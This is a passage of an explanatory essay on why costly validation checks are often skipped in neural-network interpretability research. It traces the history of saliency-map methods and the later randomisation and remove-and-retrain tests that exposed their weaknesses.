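# Why expensive validation steps get skipped in interpretability research

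## What it takes to check an interpretability claim, and what each check costs

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside neural networks, the systems behind chatbots, image classifiers and most other current AI. Their methods explain a trained network with, for example, a picture, a label for one component or a diagram of how several components work together. Since the 2010s, several of these methods have come into wide use before anyone tested whether their explanations were true of the networks. Researchers give different reasons for the delay, and comparing those reasons requires knowing what a test involves and what resources it requires.

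A typical interpretability claim is that a particular part of a network detects harmful requests. A researcher might make this claim after noticing that a component of a chatbot becomes active when users ask how to poison someone or break into an account, but not when they ask for a recipe.

A neural network is a long sequence of multiplications and additions. A chatbot's network converts a request into numbers, passes them through dozens of layers, and ends with a score for each word that could come next. The numbers it multiplies by are its *weights*, which stay the same from one request to the next. *Training* produces them. A program runs an example through the network, measures the error in the output, shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026)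 note that people therefore decide how a network learns but not what it learns. The numbers that the layers compute for a particular request are *activations*, and they change with each request. One run of a request through the network is a *forward pass*, the smallest unit for measuring how much computation a check takes.

The researcher may have found the component with a *probe*, a small classifier that learns to predict a label (here, harmful or harmless) from activations. A linear probe computes g(Wh + b), where h is the list of activations, W and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and g turns the result into a prediction. High accuracy means that harmfulness can be predicted from the activations, but it doesn't show that the chatbot uses this information, which may be left over from earlier layers.

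Saying that a component "detects" something implies that later layers use the component's output, for instance to produce a refusal. An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what the network computes, and *plausible* if it convinces a reader. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against confusing the two. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the network well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

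Plausible explanations can be false for ordinary reasons. Requests about poison share a vocabulary, so the component might respond to chemistry. Several parts of the network might each be enough to trigger a refusal, in which case incompatible diagrams all fit the evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this ambiguity as a deeper problem than sampling error, since better error bars do not remove it. Striking graphics make matters worse because they produce a strong feeling of comprehension whether or not they represent the network. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) make this point in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* with saliency maps in mind, which are images that mark the parts of an input that mattered to the output.

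### Eight checks and their costs

| Check | Result that would count against the claim, or against its usefulness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect examples | The component is also active on harmless requests | Forward passes, hours of reading |
| Random control | The same method finds a "harm detector" in a network with random weights | Often a few forward passes |
| Baseline | A list of forbidden words sorts requests equally well | Researcher days |
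| Intervention | Switching the component off leaves refusals unchanged | Forward passes for every component and input |
| Retraining | A new network does as well without the features said to matter | Training runs |
| Ground truth | The method misses a detector that someone built in on purpose | Researcher weeks |
| User test | People predict the chatbot no better with the explanation than without it | Paid participants, ethics approval |
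| Replication | Another team cannot find the component | Researcher weeks, sometimes training runs |

Most claims begin with inspection. The researcher runs a large collection of texts through the network and reads the ones the component responds to most strongly. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) object in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that what these examples seem to have in common depends on the reader's own ideas and on the choice of texts. If the only chemistry questions in the collection are about poison, a chemistry component will look like a harm detector. Selective reporting adds to the problem. *Position* (2026), a set of guidelines for interpreting models of genomic data, recommends computing scores over all test samples instead of the usual one to five successful examples, and stating how researchers chose any example they show. This takes some extra computing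 and very little else.

A *random control* runs the same method where there is nothing to find. The researcher replaces the chatbot's weights with random numbers and repeats the search. If a harm detector turns up again, the method would have produced one whatever the network had learned. (*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got apparent responses from a standard analysis.) Other random controls scramble one block of layers, rotate the activations at random, or shuffle the harmful and harmless labels. Several of these take one forward pass or less, and methods that explain an already trained network don't require retraining it. With B random copies, the smallest p-value the test can return is 1/(B + 1), so only twenty copies are needed to get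 under the customary 0.05. The control takes more compute when the method has its own training stage. For example, a sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to split activations into a dictionary of concepts, so a full control requires training another one on the random copy.

A *baseline* is another method applied to the same task that is simpler or takes fewer resources. Here it could be the list of forbidden words or a second chatbot that judges the request. If the component only ties with the word list, the claim about it may still be true, but there is less practical reason to care about it. Most of the work is in tuning the baseline as carefully as the favoured method, so that the comparison is fair. Sharkey and colleagues regard a fair comparison on real tasks that nobody picked to suit the method as the highest standard an interpretability tool can meet.

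Whether the chatbot uses the component is a causal question, and it calls for an intervention. The researcher replaces the component's activation with its value from another request (*activation patching*), or with zero or an average (*ablation*), and measures the change in output. Barez and colleagues give two scores for this. Write M for performance on the behaviour, here the number of harmful requests that the chatbot refuses:

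necessity = 1 − M(component replaced) / M(network untouched)

sufficiency = M(everything else replaced) / M(network untouched)

Suppose the chatbot refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests. It refuses 30 when the researcher replaces the component's activations, and 45 when the researcher replaces all activations except the component's. Necessity is then 1 − 30/90, or about 0.67, and sufficiency is 45/90, or 0.5. To interpret these scores, the researcher needs to compare them with scores for random components of the same size, and should also check that unrelated behaviour hasn't changed. Even then, a component with a low necessity score may matter, because backup components sometimes take over when one is off.

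Each intervention takes a forward pass. Testing a single component is trivial, but testing 10,000 components on 1,000 requests takes ten million passes, which can require too much compute for large models and long texts. Researchers then use gradients to estimate the effects of many interventions at once. The problem is worst for *circuits*, sets of components thought to carry out a behaviour together, because the connections between components need testing too.

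Deleting words or overwriting activations can also put a network into a state unlike anything in its training, and the output may change for that reason alone. Retraining avoids this problem. The researcher removes the supposedly important words from the training examples, trains a new network on what remains, and tests whether it can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) distinguishes this check from the many that keep the model fixed and vary only its inputs. Every variant requires a training run, which is affordable for a small image classifier, but almost nobody can afford one for a leading chatbot. The new network may also have learned to rely on something the old one ignored.

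*Ground truth* means a known right answer. Researchers can create it by compiling a simple program directly into a network's weights, or by forcing a network to follow a chosen procedure during training. They then check whether the interpretability method recovers what they put there. Building such a network takes weeks of skilled work, although others can reuse it with little effort. Planting the procedure is useful because a network trained in the ordinary way may not have learned the one researchers expect, but the resulting network may not resemble ordinary ones.

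*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) ranks evaluations by how close they come to real use. In the most realistic ones, domain experts, such as doctors making diagnoses, use the explanations in their actual work. The next level uses lay participants, who are cheaper and easier to recruit, on simplified tasks such as predicting a model's output from an explanation and an input. The cheapest evaluations replace people with a formal proxy, so they don't need ethics approval either.

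Even a successful user test does not show that an explanation is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflect how the model works.

In a replication, another team repeats the study with the original code or from scratch. Barez and colleagues write that this is laborious in interpretability because there are many settings to choose, the training procedures are demanding, and results vary with factors that should not matter. The original team can do a partial check with less work by repeating the method under several random seeds and reporting how closely the findings agree.

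### Why there is no single score

People who build more capable models can settle many disputes with a public test. For example, they can score every model on a set of mathematics problems with an answer key, and ideas that never raise the score tend to disappear. There is no answer key for explanations of an ordinary network, and if Jacovi and Goldberg are right, nobody could hire people to write one.

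The available substitutes can give conflicting results. Two common scores apply to explanations that pick out the words behind a network's decision. *Sufficiency* here is the fall in the network's confidence when only those words remain, so a small fall is good. *Comprehensiveness* is the fall when those words are removed, so a large fall is good. Suppose a network is 95% confident that "how do I build a bomb to blow up a bank" is harmful, and an explanation picks out "bomb". With only "bomb", the confidence is 90%, and the five-point fall is a good sufficiency score. Without "bomb", the confidence is 93% because "blow up" is still there, and the two-point fall is a bad comprehensiveness score. Both measurements are correct. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open exactly what an explanation means and which comparisons are relevant to it, and that the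 choice has to come from the intended use. A lender explaining a refused loan and an engineer looking for a bug may rightly make different choices.

Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, also worry that a team can measure a score carefully, with error bars, without knowing whether it tracks the property of interest. Proxy metrics of this sort, which are easy to compute and stand in for whether a method works, became important for sparse autoencoders.

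### Competing explanations for skipped checks

The most common explanation for skipped validation is that it takes too many resources. Sharkey and colleagues blame the time and mental effort required, and Barez and colleagues concede that their full set of evaluations may be too expensive for large studies.

Others attribute skipped checks to weak incentives. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) propose a conference track for refutations, arguing that machine-learning conferences have no robust process for correcting flawed papers they have accepted. If so, a researcher who spends two months on someone else's error may get little credit for it. Missing software may be another cause. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023) presented *Quantus* as the first toolkit to let researchers evaluate explanations both exhaustively and quickly. The lack of ground truth may also discourage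 checking, since a method's defenders can always reply that the check was at fault.

The remaining explanation is that postponing validation is sometimes right. Olah and Jermyn compare interpretability to biology when people first saw cells through a microscope. Discovery came before quantification, and some patterns are too intricate to be artifacts of the instrument. Olah and Jermyn add that researchers can very easily fool themselves this way. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept formal proxies in place of human tests while a method is immature, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses, from its statistical demands. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a call for firmer foundations in explainability research, reject the related argument that quick methods bring quick practical insight and that theory can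 follow, as it did in deep learning. They argue that explainability has no signal as clear as the measurable performance that showed which deep learning methods worked.

Each of these explanations implies a different pattern of timing. If researchers skip checks because they take too many resources, the less demanding checks should appear early, in the paper that introduces a method or soon after, and only the demanding ones should come late. A check should also become more common once it takes fewer resources. If the obstacle is software, a check should spread once someone releases a package for it, even if it takes as much compute as before. If ground truth is scarce, known-answer tests would be late, but random controls, baselines and interventions would not. If researchers gain little from running checks, all checks would be late regardless of the resources they take, and the people who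 finally ran them would often be outsiders who could publish a critical paper. If researchers reasonably chose to wait, papers would present their claims as hypotheses, and the check would arrive before anyone relied on the method for an important decision.

The random control is the most informative case for judging whether researchers skip checks because of the resources required. In its simple forms, it takes almost no time or compute, requires no answer key and needs little special software. Even if such controls came late, the resources required could still explain the delay, because a control that runs in a minute may take weeks to think of. But only whoever designs the control first has to spend those weeks. If later papers on the same kind of method still leave it out after the recipe is public, the resources required are a poor explanation for the omission.

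## 2013 to 2017: saliency maps are adopted on how they look

Saliency maps are an early case for comparing these explanations, because medical researchers were using them by 2016, before the main criticisms appeared. Most saliency maps explain the output of an image classifier, a network that scores an image for each class it can recognise, such as "tabby cat" or "fireboat". The brightest pixels are supposed to be the ones that mattered most to one of those scores.

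### How the methods work

The simplest map is the gradient of the class score, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied to large image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Let S(x) be the score for one class, given an image x. The gradient has one entry per pixel, and each entry is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. The map shows the size of each entry:

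M_i(x) = |∂S/∂x_i|

A network with two inputs and no hidden layers shows what a gradient saliency map measures. Suppose f(x) = w1x1 + w2x2, with w1 = 3, w2 = 1, x1 = 1 and x2 = 10. The score is 3 + 10 = 13. The gradient is (3, 1), the same as the weights, so the map marks x1 as three times as important as x2, even though x2 contributed 10 of the 13 points. The gradient correctly measures the effect of small changes, since raising x1 by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the score and raising x2 by 0.1 adds only 0.1. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives (3, 10), which is how much each input contributed. Someone who asks which input "mattered" could mean the one that contributed more or the one whose small changes affect the score more.

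In this example, the gradient is the same for every input, but in a deep network it varies from image to image. Simonyan and colleagues justify the method by treating the network as roughly linear near the given image. On photographs, the resulting maps tend to look like scattered dots, and several later methods produce cleaner maps.

*Guided backpropagation*, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Striving for Simplicity*, alters the backward pass, the computation that works back from the score to the pixels. Many image networks contain *ReLUs*, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. When a signal R travels backwards and reaches a ReLU, the two methods treat it differently:

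plain gradient: R continues if the unit's input was positive

guided backpropagation: R continues if the unit's input was positive and R is also positive

The second rule discards everything that would lower the activation under study. The resulting pictures are much sharper but, as Springenberg and colleagues note, no longer show a true gradient.

*Grad-CAM*, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, uses the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. This layer holds a stack of coarse grids (14 by 14 in two common networks), and each grid A_k records where in the image some learned feature appears. The method weights each grid by its average gradient, adds the grids together and sets negative values to zero:

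a_k = average of ∂S/∂A_k over all positions in the grid

map = ReLU(a_1A_1 + a_2A_2 + …)

This gives a blurry patch over one region. To add detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply it by a guided backpropagation map and call the result Guided Grad-CAM.

*Integrated gradients* addresses a different problem. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that the gradient can be zero for an input that obviously mattered. Their example is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from then on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would have been 0 without the input. Their method averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference image x′, usually a black one, to the actual image:

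IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × (average of ∂S/∂x_i along the line from x′ to x)

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so it averages 0.5. The result is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole change in output.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, observed that the gradient fluctuates sharply between images that look identical to a person. They add random noise to the image, compute a map, repeat this n times and average:

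SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × [M(x + noise_1) + … + M(x + noise_n)]

About 50 noisy copies are enough, since further copies barely change the picture.

### The evidence in the original papers

Simonyan and colleagues showed maps for randomly selected test images, so they did not choose the examples for their looks. They also entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, in which programs name the objects in photographs and draw boxes around them. Their error rate was 46.4%, against the winner's 29.9%, a respectable result for a network trained only on image labels, without boxes. But the score also depended on a separate colour-segmentation program, which turned each map into an outline of the object. The contest also measured only whether the box was in the right place. If a network recognised boats by the water around them, an accurate map would highlight the water and score badly.

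A more direct test was already available. A month earlier, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) had described covering parts of an image and measuring how the classifier's output changed. This intervention takes one forward pass for each covered patch.

Guided backpropagation was published with the least evidence. Springenberg and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether image networks need pooling layers, which shrink the image between other layers, and they devised the method to inspect the network they had built. They reported that its pictures were sharper than those from two older methods.

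Selvaraju and colleagues did far more testing. In their first human study, 43 online workers saw maps made from photographs containing two kinds of object and said which of the two each map depicted. They were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation, while guessing would give about 50%. In the second, 54 workers compared maps from a more accurate and a less accurate network that had given the same correct answer. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated the more accurate network more reliable by 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with guided backpropagation. This small gap is odd if the ratings depend on how well a map explains the decision, because workers in the first study did no better than guessing when they used guided backpropagation to identify the object.

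The Grad-CAM paper also tested faithfulness, by comparing each method's maps with maps of how much the model's score changed when patches of the image were covered. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, where 1 means the two maps order the pixels identically and 0 means the orderings are unrelated. Grad-CAM did better, but its maps still agreed weakly with the only direct measurement in the comparison.

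The Grad-CAM paper's most convincing evidence is a case in which a map led to a prediction. A network trained to tell doctors from nurses did well on images from the same search engine as its training data, but less well (82%) on a new test set. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which prompted the researchers to count the men and women in the training images. They found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they balanced the data and retrained the network, accuracy rose to 90%. Counting the images first would have revealed the same imbalance without the map.

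Sundararajan and colleagues considered empirical tests and rejected them. Deleting the pixels that a map ranks highest produces unfamiliar images, as described earlier. Scoring maps against hand-drawn boxes penalises a map for marking the leaf under a butterfly, even when the network used the leaf. They therefore listed axioms, properties that any good method should have. Under *sensitivity*, if an image and the reference differ in one feature and get different outputs, that feature must receive some credit. Under *implementation invariance*, two networks that always give the same outputs must get the same maps. Under *completeness*, the credits must add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the image and the reference. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation fail sensitivity, while integrated gradients satisfies all three axioms.

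These are real guarantees, but they leave the choice of reference image open, and different references can give very different maps. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that only their method satisfied certain axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) that later work found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. They provide four new sets of axioms that do single out the method within a class of methods.

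Smilkov and colleagues were the most explicit about relying on appearance. They wrote that they had no ground truth to score against, so they would follow earlier papers and judge by eye. They inspected 200 random images for "visual coherence", meaning that the highlights fall on the object, not the background, and found SmoothGrad more coherent than integrated gradients or the plain gradient. They also checked whether the maps for two objects in one photograph each highlighted the right one. They acknowledged that the dots in the plain gradient might accurately describe the network. If so, smoothing them away makes the map less faithful.

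### Why appearance persuaded people

When a saliency map outlines a cat, the map alone does not show whether the network relied on the cat or the method traced the strongest edges in the photograph, which often belong to the cat.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) analysed guided backpropagation in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, using a small network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Each of its filters responds to small patches of the image. As guided backpropagation passes the signal back through the network, it keeps only the filters that responded to a patch, and only with positive weights, so the filters add up to something resembling the patch. With enough filters, the map is approximately the input image, whichever class the researcher asks about. In the plain gradient, positive and negative weights cancel and leave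 random noise, which is appropriate for an untrained network. Nie and colleagues also found that in a trained network, the plain gradient changed greatly from class to class, while the guided maps hardly changed.

Selvaraju and colleagues reported in 2016, almost two years after guided backpropagation appeared, that its maps for the cat and the dog in one photograph were nearly identical. Anyone could have noticed this earlier by asking for a map of a second class. That check takes one more backward pass and needs no ground truth, so the work involved cannot explain why users skipped it. Springenberg and colleagues had offered the method as a way to see what units in a network respond to, so some of the fault lies with later users who treated the maps as reasons for a decision.

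Presentation choices also change how a map looks, and Smilkov and colleagues describe several. Ignoring the sign of the gradient made maps of ImageNet photographs clearer. A map can come out almost entirely black if the most extreme values aren't capped. Multiplying a map by the original photograph sharpens it, but they warn that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. Each choice is defensible, but researchers who make such choices by looking at the results will tend to end up with maps that match what they expected to see.

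### From computer vision to medical images

Saliency maps were easy to make. A plain gradient map takes a single backward pass, and Selvaraju and colleagues say Grad-CAM takes orders of magnitude less computation than covering up patches of the image. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* offered software for this family of methods in June 2016. Selvaraju and colleagues released code and an online demonstration that October, and their method worked on existing networks without retraining. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that "even novice practitioners" could apply integrated gradients, since it needs only a loop of 20 to 300 calls to a standard gradient function.

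Software for evaluating the maps came much later. Quantus, the toolkit described earlier, dates from 2023. This fits the view that missing tools delay validation, but only for the more elaborate checks. A simpler check, generating a map for a different class, required only changing the class number in the existing code.

In an early medical application, Sundararajan and colleagues used integrated gradients in March 2017 to explain a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. They suggested that specialists might use the maps to build trust in the network and to decide borderline cases. As evidence they showed a retinal photograph in which the highlighted spots coincided with visible lesions. The map gave positive values to the rims of the lesions and negative values to the interiors, so they concluded that the network focuses on the boundary.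 The network may well do so, but the map could also have highlighted the boundary simply because it is an edge, and the example includes no test to distinguish the two explanations.

Leavitt and Morcos cite nine medical-imaging papers that applied saliency methods. Five of them, one from 2016 and four from 2017, predate the systematic randomisation tests that began in 2018. Of the other four, two date from 2018 and two from 2019. These papers are examples rather than a complete count. Leavitt and Morcos warn that deploying saliency maps uncritically poses a significant safety risk, but they do not describe a patient harmed by one.

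### Warnings in 2016 and 2017

Critics raised concerns before the tests of 2018. In June 2016, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton cautioned that saliency maps may mislead because they are only local, so moving one pixel may produce a very different map. He also warned that researchers who tune explanations to satisfy people's subjective demands could, deliberately or not, produce plausible but false explanations. In February 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that evaluation in the field largely rested on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". By their count, Google Scholar listed more than 20,000 publications on interpretability in machine learning from the previous five years.

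In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) considered a linear network with two inputs. The first contains a signal plus a disturbance, and the second contains only the disturbance. To recover the signal, the network subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). If the signal is 0.5 and the disturbance is 2, the inputs are 2.5 and 2 and the output is 0.5. A gradient map marks both inputs as equally important, although the second contains no information about the signal. The map correctly describes the network, which uses both inputs, but it would mislead a doctor looking for signs of disease. Guided backpropagation gives the same result, because it differs from the gradient only at ReLUs and a linear network has none. Kindermans and colleagues argued that a method should work on linear models before anyone trusts it on networks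 with millions of parameters.

In November 2017 an overlapping team published a second test in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017). They shifted the pixel values a network receives and adjusted the network to compensate, so that every prediction stayed the same. A reliable saliency map should stay the same too. In the earlier example, f(x) = 3x1 + x2, if black starts at 0, subtracting 1 from every brightness value changes the inputs (1, 10) to (0, 9) and black to −1. Adding 4 to the output then restores the score of 13.

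| Method | Map on the original scale | Map on the shifted scale |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Gradient × input | (3, 10) | (0, 9) |
| Integrated gradients, reference of zeros | (3, 10) | (0, 9) |
| Integrated gradients, black reference | (3, 10) | (3, 10) |

Kindermans and colleagues found the same result in a small network that reads handwritten digits. When they shifted the pixels by a pattern of checkered boxes instead of a constant, the predictions again stayed the same, but the boxes appeared in the integrated gradients maps, even with a black reference. A defender could object that nobody preprocesses images this way, and Kindermans and colleagues agree that putting all data on a standard scale avoids some of the failures. Guided backpropagation passed the constant-shift test even though it can produce something close to a copy of the photograph.

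The experiment used a three-layer network and ten rounds of training, so compute was no obstacle. Been Kim of Google Brain co-wrote *SmoothGrad* as well as both papers by Kindermans and colleagues and the critique with Doshi-Velez. *SmoothGrad* appeared four months after the Doshi-Velez critique and still relied on visual judgement. At least some of the people designing saliency methods knew the problem well, but they had no agreed measure to use instead.

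### Leavitt and Morcos's post-mortem

By 2020, Leavitt and Morcos had enough evidence to use saliency as a case study of how reliance on intuition had produced "illusory progress". The workshop version of their paper lists five impediments: too few falsifiable hypotheses, the allure of visualisation, methods built on unverified principles, too little measurement, and too few tests with users. They argue that gradients emphasise edges, which also draw human attention, so the maps tend to match a viewer's expectations whether or not they reflect the network.

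They also cite two studies of whether the maps help people. In a 2017 experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, seeing saliency maps did not make people better at predicting how a network would answer questions about images. In a 2020 study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, the maps helped only weakly.

Some parts of the case are weaker than others. The longer version of the paper criticizes many saliency methods for giving different maps for two networks with identical outputs. The workshop version is more cautious, because a researcher who wants to know how two networks differ internally needs a method that distinguishes them. The criticism that these methods rely on intuition also fits guided backpropagation and *SmoothGrad* much better than Grad-CAM, whose creators ran two human studies and compared it with an intervention.

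Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to keep using intuition, but as a source of hypotheses that an experiment could refute. If a map highlights a cat's ears, for example, the next step would be to cover the ears and see whether the model's score for "cat" falls. Six years later, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) were still arguing, in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, that interpretability methods must produce falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims.

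## 2018 to 2022: a cheap test and an expensive one for saliency maps

In 2018, two papers from Google Brain tested popular saliency methods. One replaced a network's weights with random numbers and checked whether the maps changed, a test that requires no training. The other deleted the pixels each map ranked highest and trained more than a thousand new networks on what was left. Been Kim, who had co-written *SmoothGrad* the year before, was an author of both.

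### Randomising the weights

A saliency map can help someone debug a network only if it depends on the network's weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They computed a map for a trained network, replaced trained weights with random numbers, computed a second map for the same image, and measured how similar the two maps were. A saliency method failed the test if the maps closely matched.

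In the *cascading* version, they randomised the weights in steps from the output back towards the image, computing a new map after each step, until no trained weights remained. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a widely available photograph classifier. In the *layer-by-layer* version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained, to see which layers each map depended on. They also tested small networks that recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing.

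They measured similarity in four ways. Two were rank correlations, which compare how two maps order the pixels; one kept the sign of each value and the other discarded it. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two maps patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. They also compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with pure noise to get a baseline for unrelated maps, and all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

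Guided backpropagation failed the test because its maps hardly changed however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which is partly built from those maps, failed for the same reason. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed.

The results for integrated gradients and the simpler gradient × input depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the attributions. The outline of a bird was still visible in their maps after several steps of randomisation. The rank correlation with the original maps reflected this resemblance when signs were ignored, but fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised when signs were included.

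Both results can be true. Suppose an image has four pixels with values (0, 0, 5, 10), where 0 is black, and the class score is a weighted sum of them. With trained weights of (1, −2, 3, −1), gradient × input is (0, 0, 15, −10). With random weights of (−1, 2, −2, 2), it is (0, 0, −10, 20). If the map shows only the size of each value, it marks the two bright pixels in both cases. If it also shows the signs, the third pixel raises the score with the trained weights, and the fourth raises it with the random weights. The resemblance comes from the image, because a black pixel gets zero whatever the weights are.

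Edges can also appear in a map even when the network has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single random filter. In a uniform region, the same units are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes and so does the gradient, which makes the edge visible in the map. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures that closely resembled guided backpropagation maps.

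The problem also occurred with medical images. Adebayo and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays, then did the same after randomising all its weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor could not have told from either map whether the network had learned anything.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until each network classified more than 95% of its training images correctly. The networks had to memorise these images and could only guess on new ones. A map that explains how images relate to labels should differ between such a network and one trained on the true labels. The gradient and *SmoothGrad* maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more fragmented. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer. The integrated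 gradients maps kept the digit's shape, but many of their values changed sign. This test requires training a new network for each dataset, and Adebayo and colleagues ran it only on the digit and clothing datasets.

### Removing pixels and retraining

A method can pass weight randomisation and still highlight the wrong pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether the highlighted pixels contain the information that a classifier needs. Their procedure is called ROAR, for RemOve And Retrain:

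1. Train a network and compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In every image, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The further the accuracy falls, the better the map was at finding useful pixels.

Skipping the third step and showing the altered images to the original network would take much less computation. Hooker and colleagues tried this with a ResNet-50 that classified 76.68% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly. When they deleted 90% of the pixels at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but networks retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still in the images. The original network failed mainly because it had never seen images like these, so any saliency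 method would have looked successful on this test.

They confirmed this on artificial data where only 4 of the 16 inputs were known to be informative. They deleted the 12 useless inputs first, which is the worst possible order. Accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, so this ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless inputs (75% of the total) were gone.

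Hooker and colleagues compared each method with two controls that don't use the network, a random ranking and a Sobel filter (a standard edge detector). The table gives results for two photo datasets, Food 101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (birds). The methods in the last three rows each combine many noisy copies of the plain gradient.

| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy on Food 101 with 90% removed | Accuracy on Birdsnap with 90% removed |
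|---|---|---|
| (Nothing removed) | 84.54% | 66.65% |
| Random | 68.37% | 38.12% |
| Sobel edge filter | 69.58% | 44.33% |
| Gradient | 78.36% | 56.08% |
| Integrated gradients | 80.87% | 60.30% |
| Guided backpropagation | 75.69% | 59.76% |
| SmoothGrad | 83.14% | 65.02% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 8.34% | 12.40% |
| VarGrad | 15.69% | 9.23% |

Removing the 90% of pixels that *SmoothGrad* ranked highest lowered the Food 101 classifier's accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 16. On ImageNet, the retrained networks had 66.75% accuracy when pixels were ranked by the gradient, 68.20% with integrated gradients and 70.38% with guided backpropagation. All three did worse than a random ranking, which gave 63.53%, because removing the most informative pixels should lower accuracy more.

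Hooker and colleagues write that these three methods did worse than the random ranking at every removal fraction. This slightly overstates their results, because guided backpropagation did a little better than random at 10% removal on all three datasets.

The results also depend on how signs are treated. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed value, so a pixel with a large negative gradient counted as one of the least important, whereas Simonyan and colleagues' original gradient map ignored the sign. When Hooker and colleagues squared the values first, which gives the same order as ignoring the sign, all three methods did slightly better than random. This suggests that the standard methods were about as good as guessing, rather than reliably worse.

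SmoothGrad-Squared squares each of *SmoothGrad*'s noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes the variance of the maps instead. Squaring greatly improved SmoothGrad's results on this test, though Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why. The squared version was the default in the public code but does not appear in the *SmoothGrad* paper, so people who ran the code with its default settings were using a different method from the published one.

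### What the two tests cost

The number of training runs in ROAR follows from its design:

18 methods × 5 fractions × 5 repeats × 3 datasets = 1,350 training runs

The repeats are necessary because two networks trained on the same images can differ in accuracy. Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, keeping the highest-ranked pixels and deleting the rest, for a total of 2,700 runs. Each run took 32,000 training steps on ImageNet or 20,000 on either of the other two datasets, so the 1,350 removal runs alone took about 32 million steps. They first had to compute maps for every image, including ImageNet's 1.28 million training images.

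Cascading randomisation of Inception v3 requires 18 maps per image, one for the trained network and one after each of the 17 steps. A gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass, so testing the gradient on 1,000 photographs takes 18,000 of each. The first epoch of ImageNet training takes about 70 times as many, and training typically runs for dozens of epochs. Methods that average many gradients take more computation to test, but weight randomisation never requires training, and Adebayo and colleagues downloaded Inception v3 already trained.

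### Disputes over weight randomisation

Critics questioned whether failing the test shows that a method ignores the network's weights. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image. A random network may respond to the digit because the image contains nothing else, and a trained network should respond to it because the digit determines the answer. The two maps can then be similar even if the method depends on the weights. Many ImageNet photographs have the same problem because they show one object in the centre.

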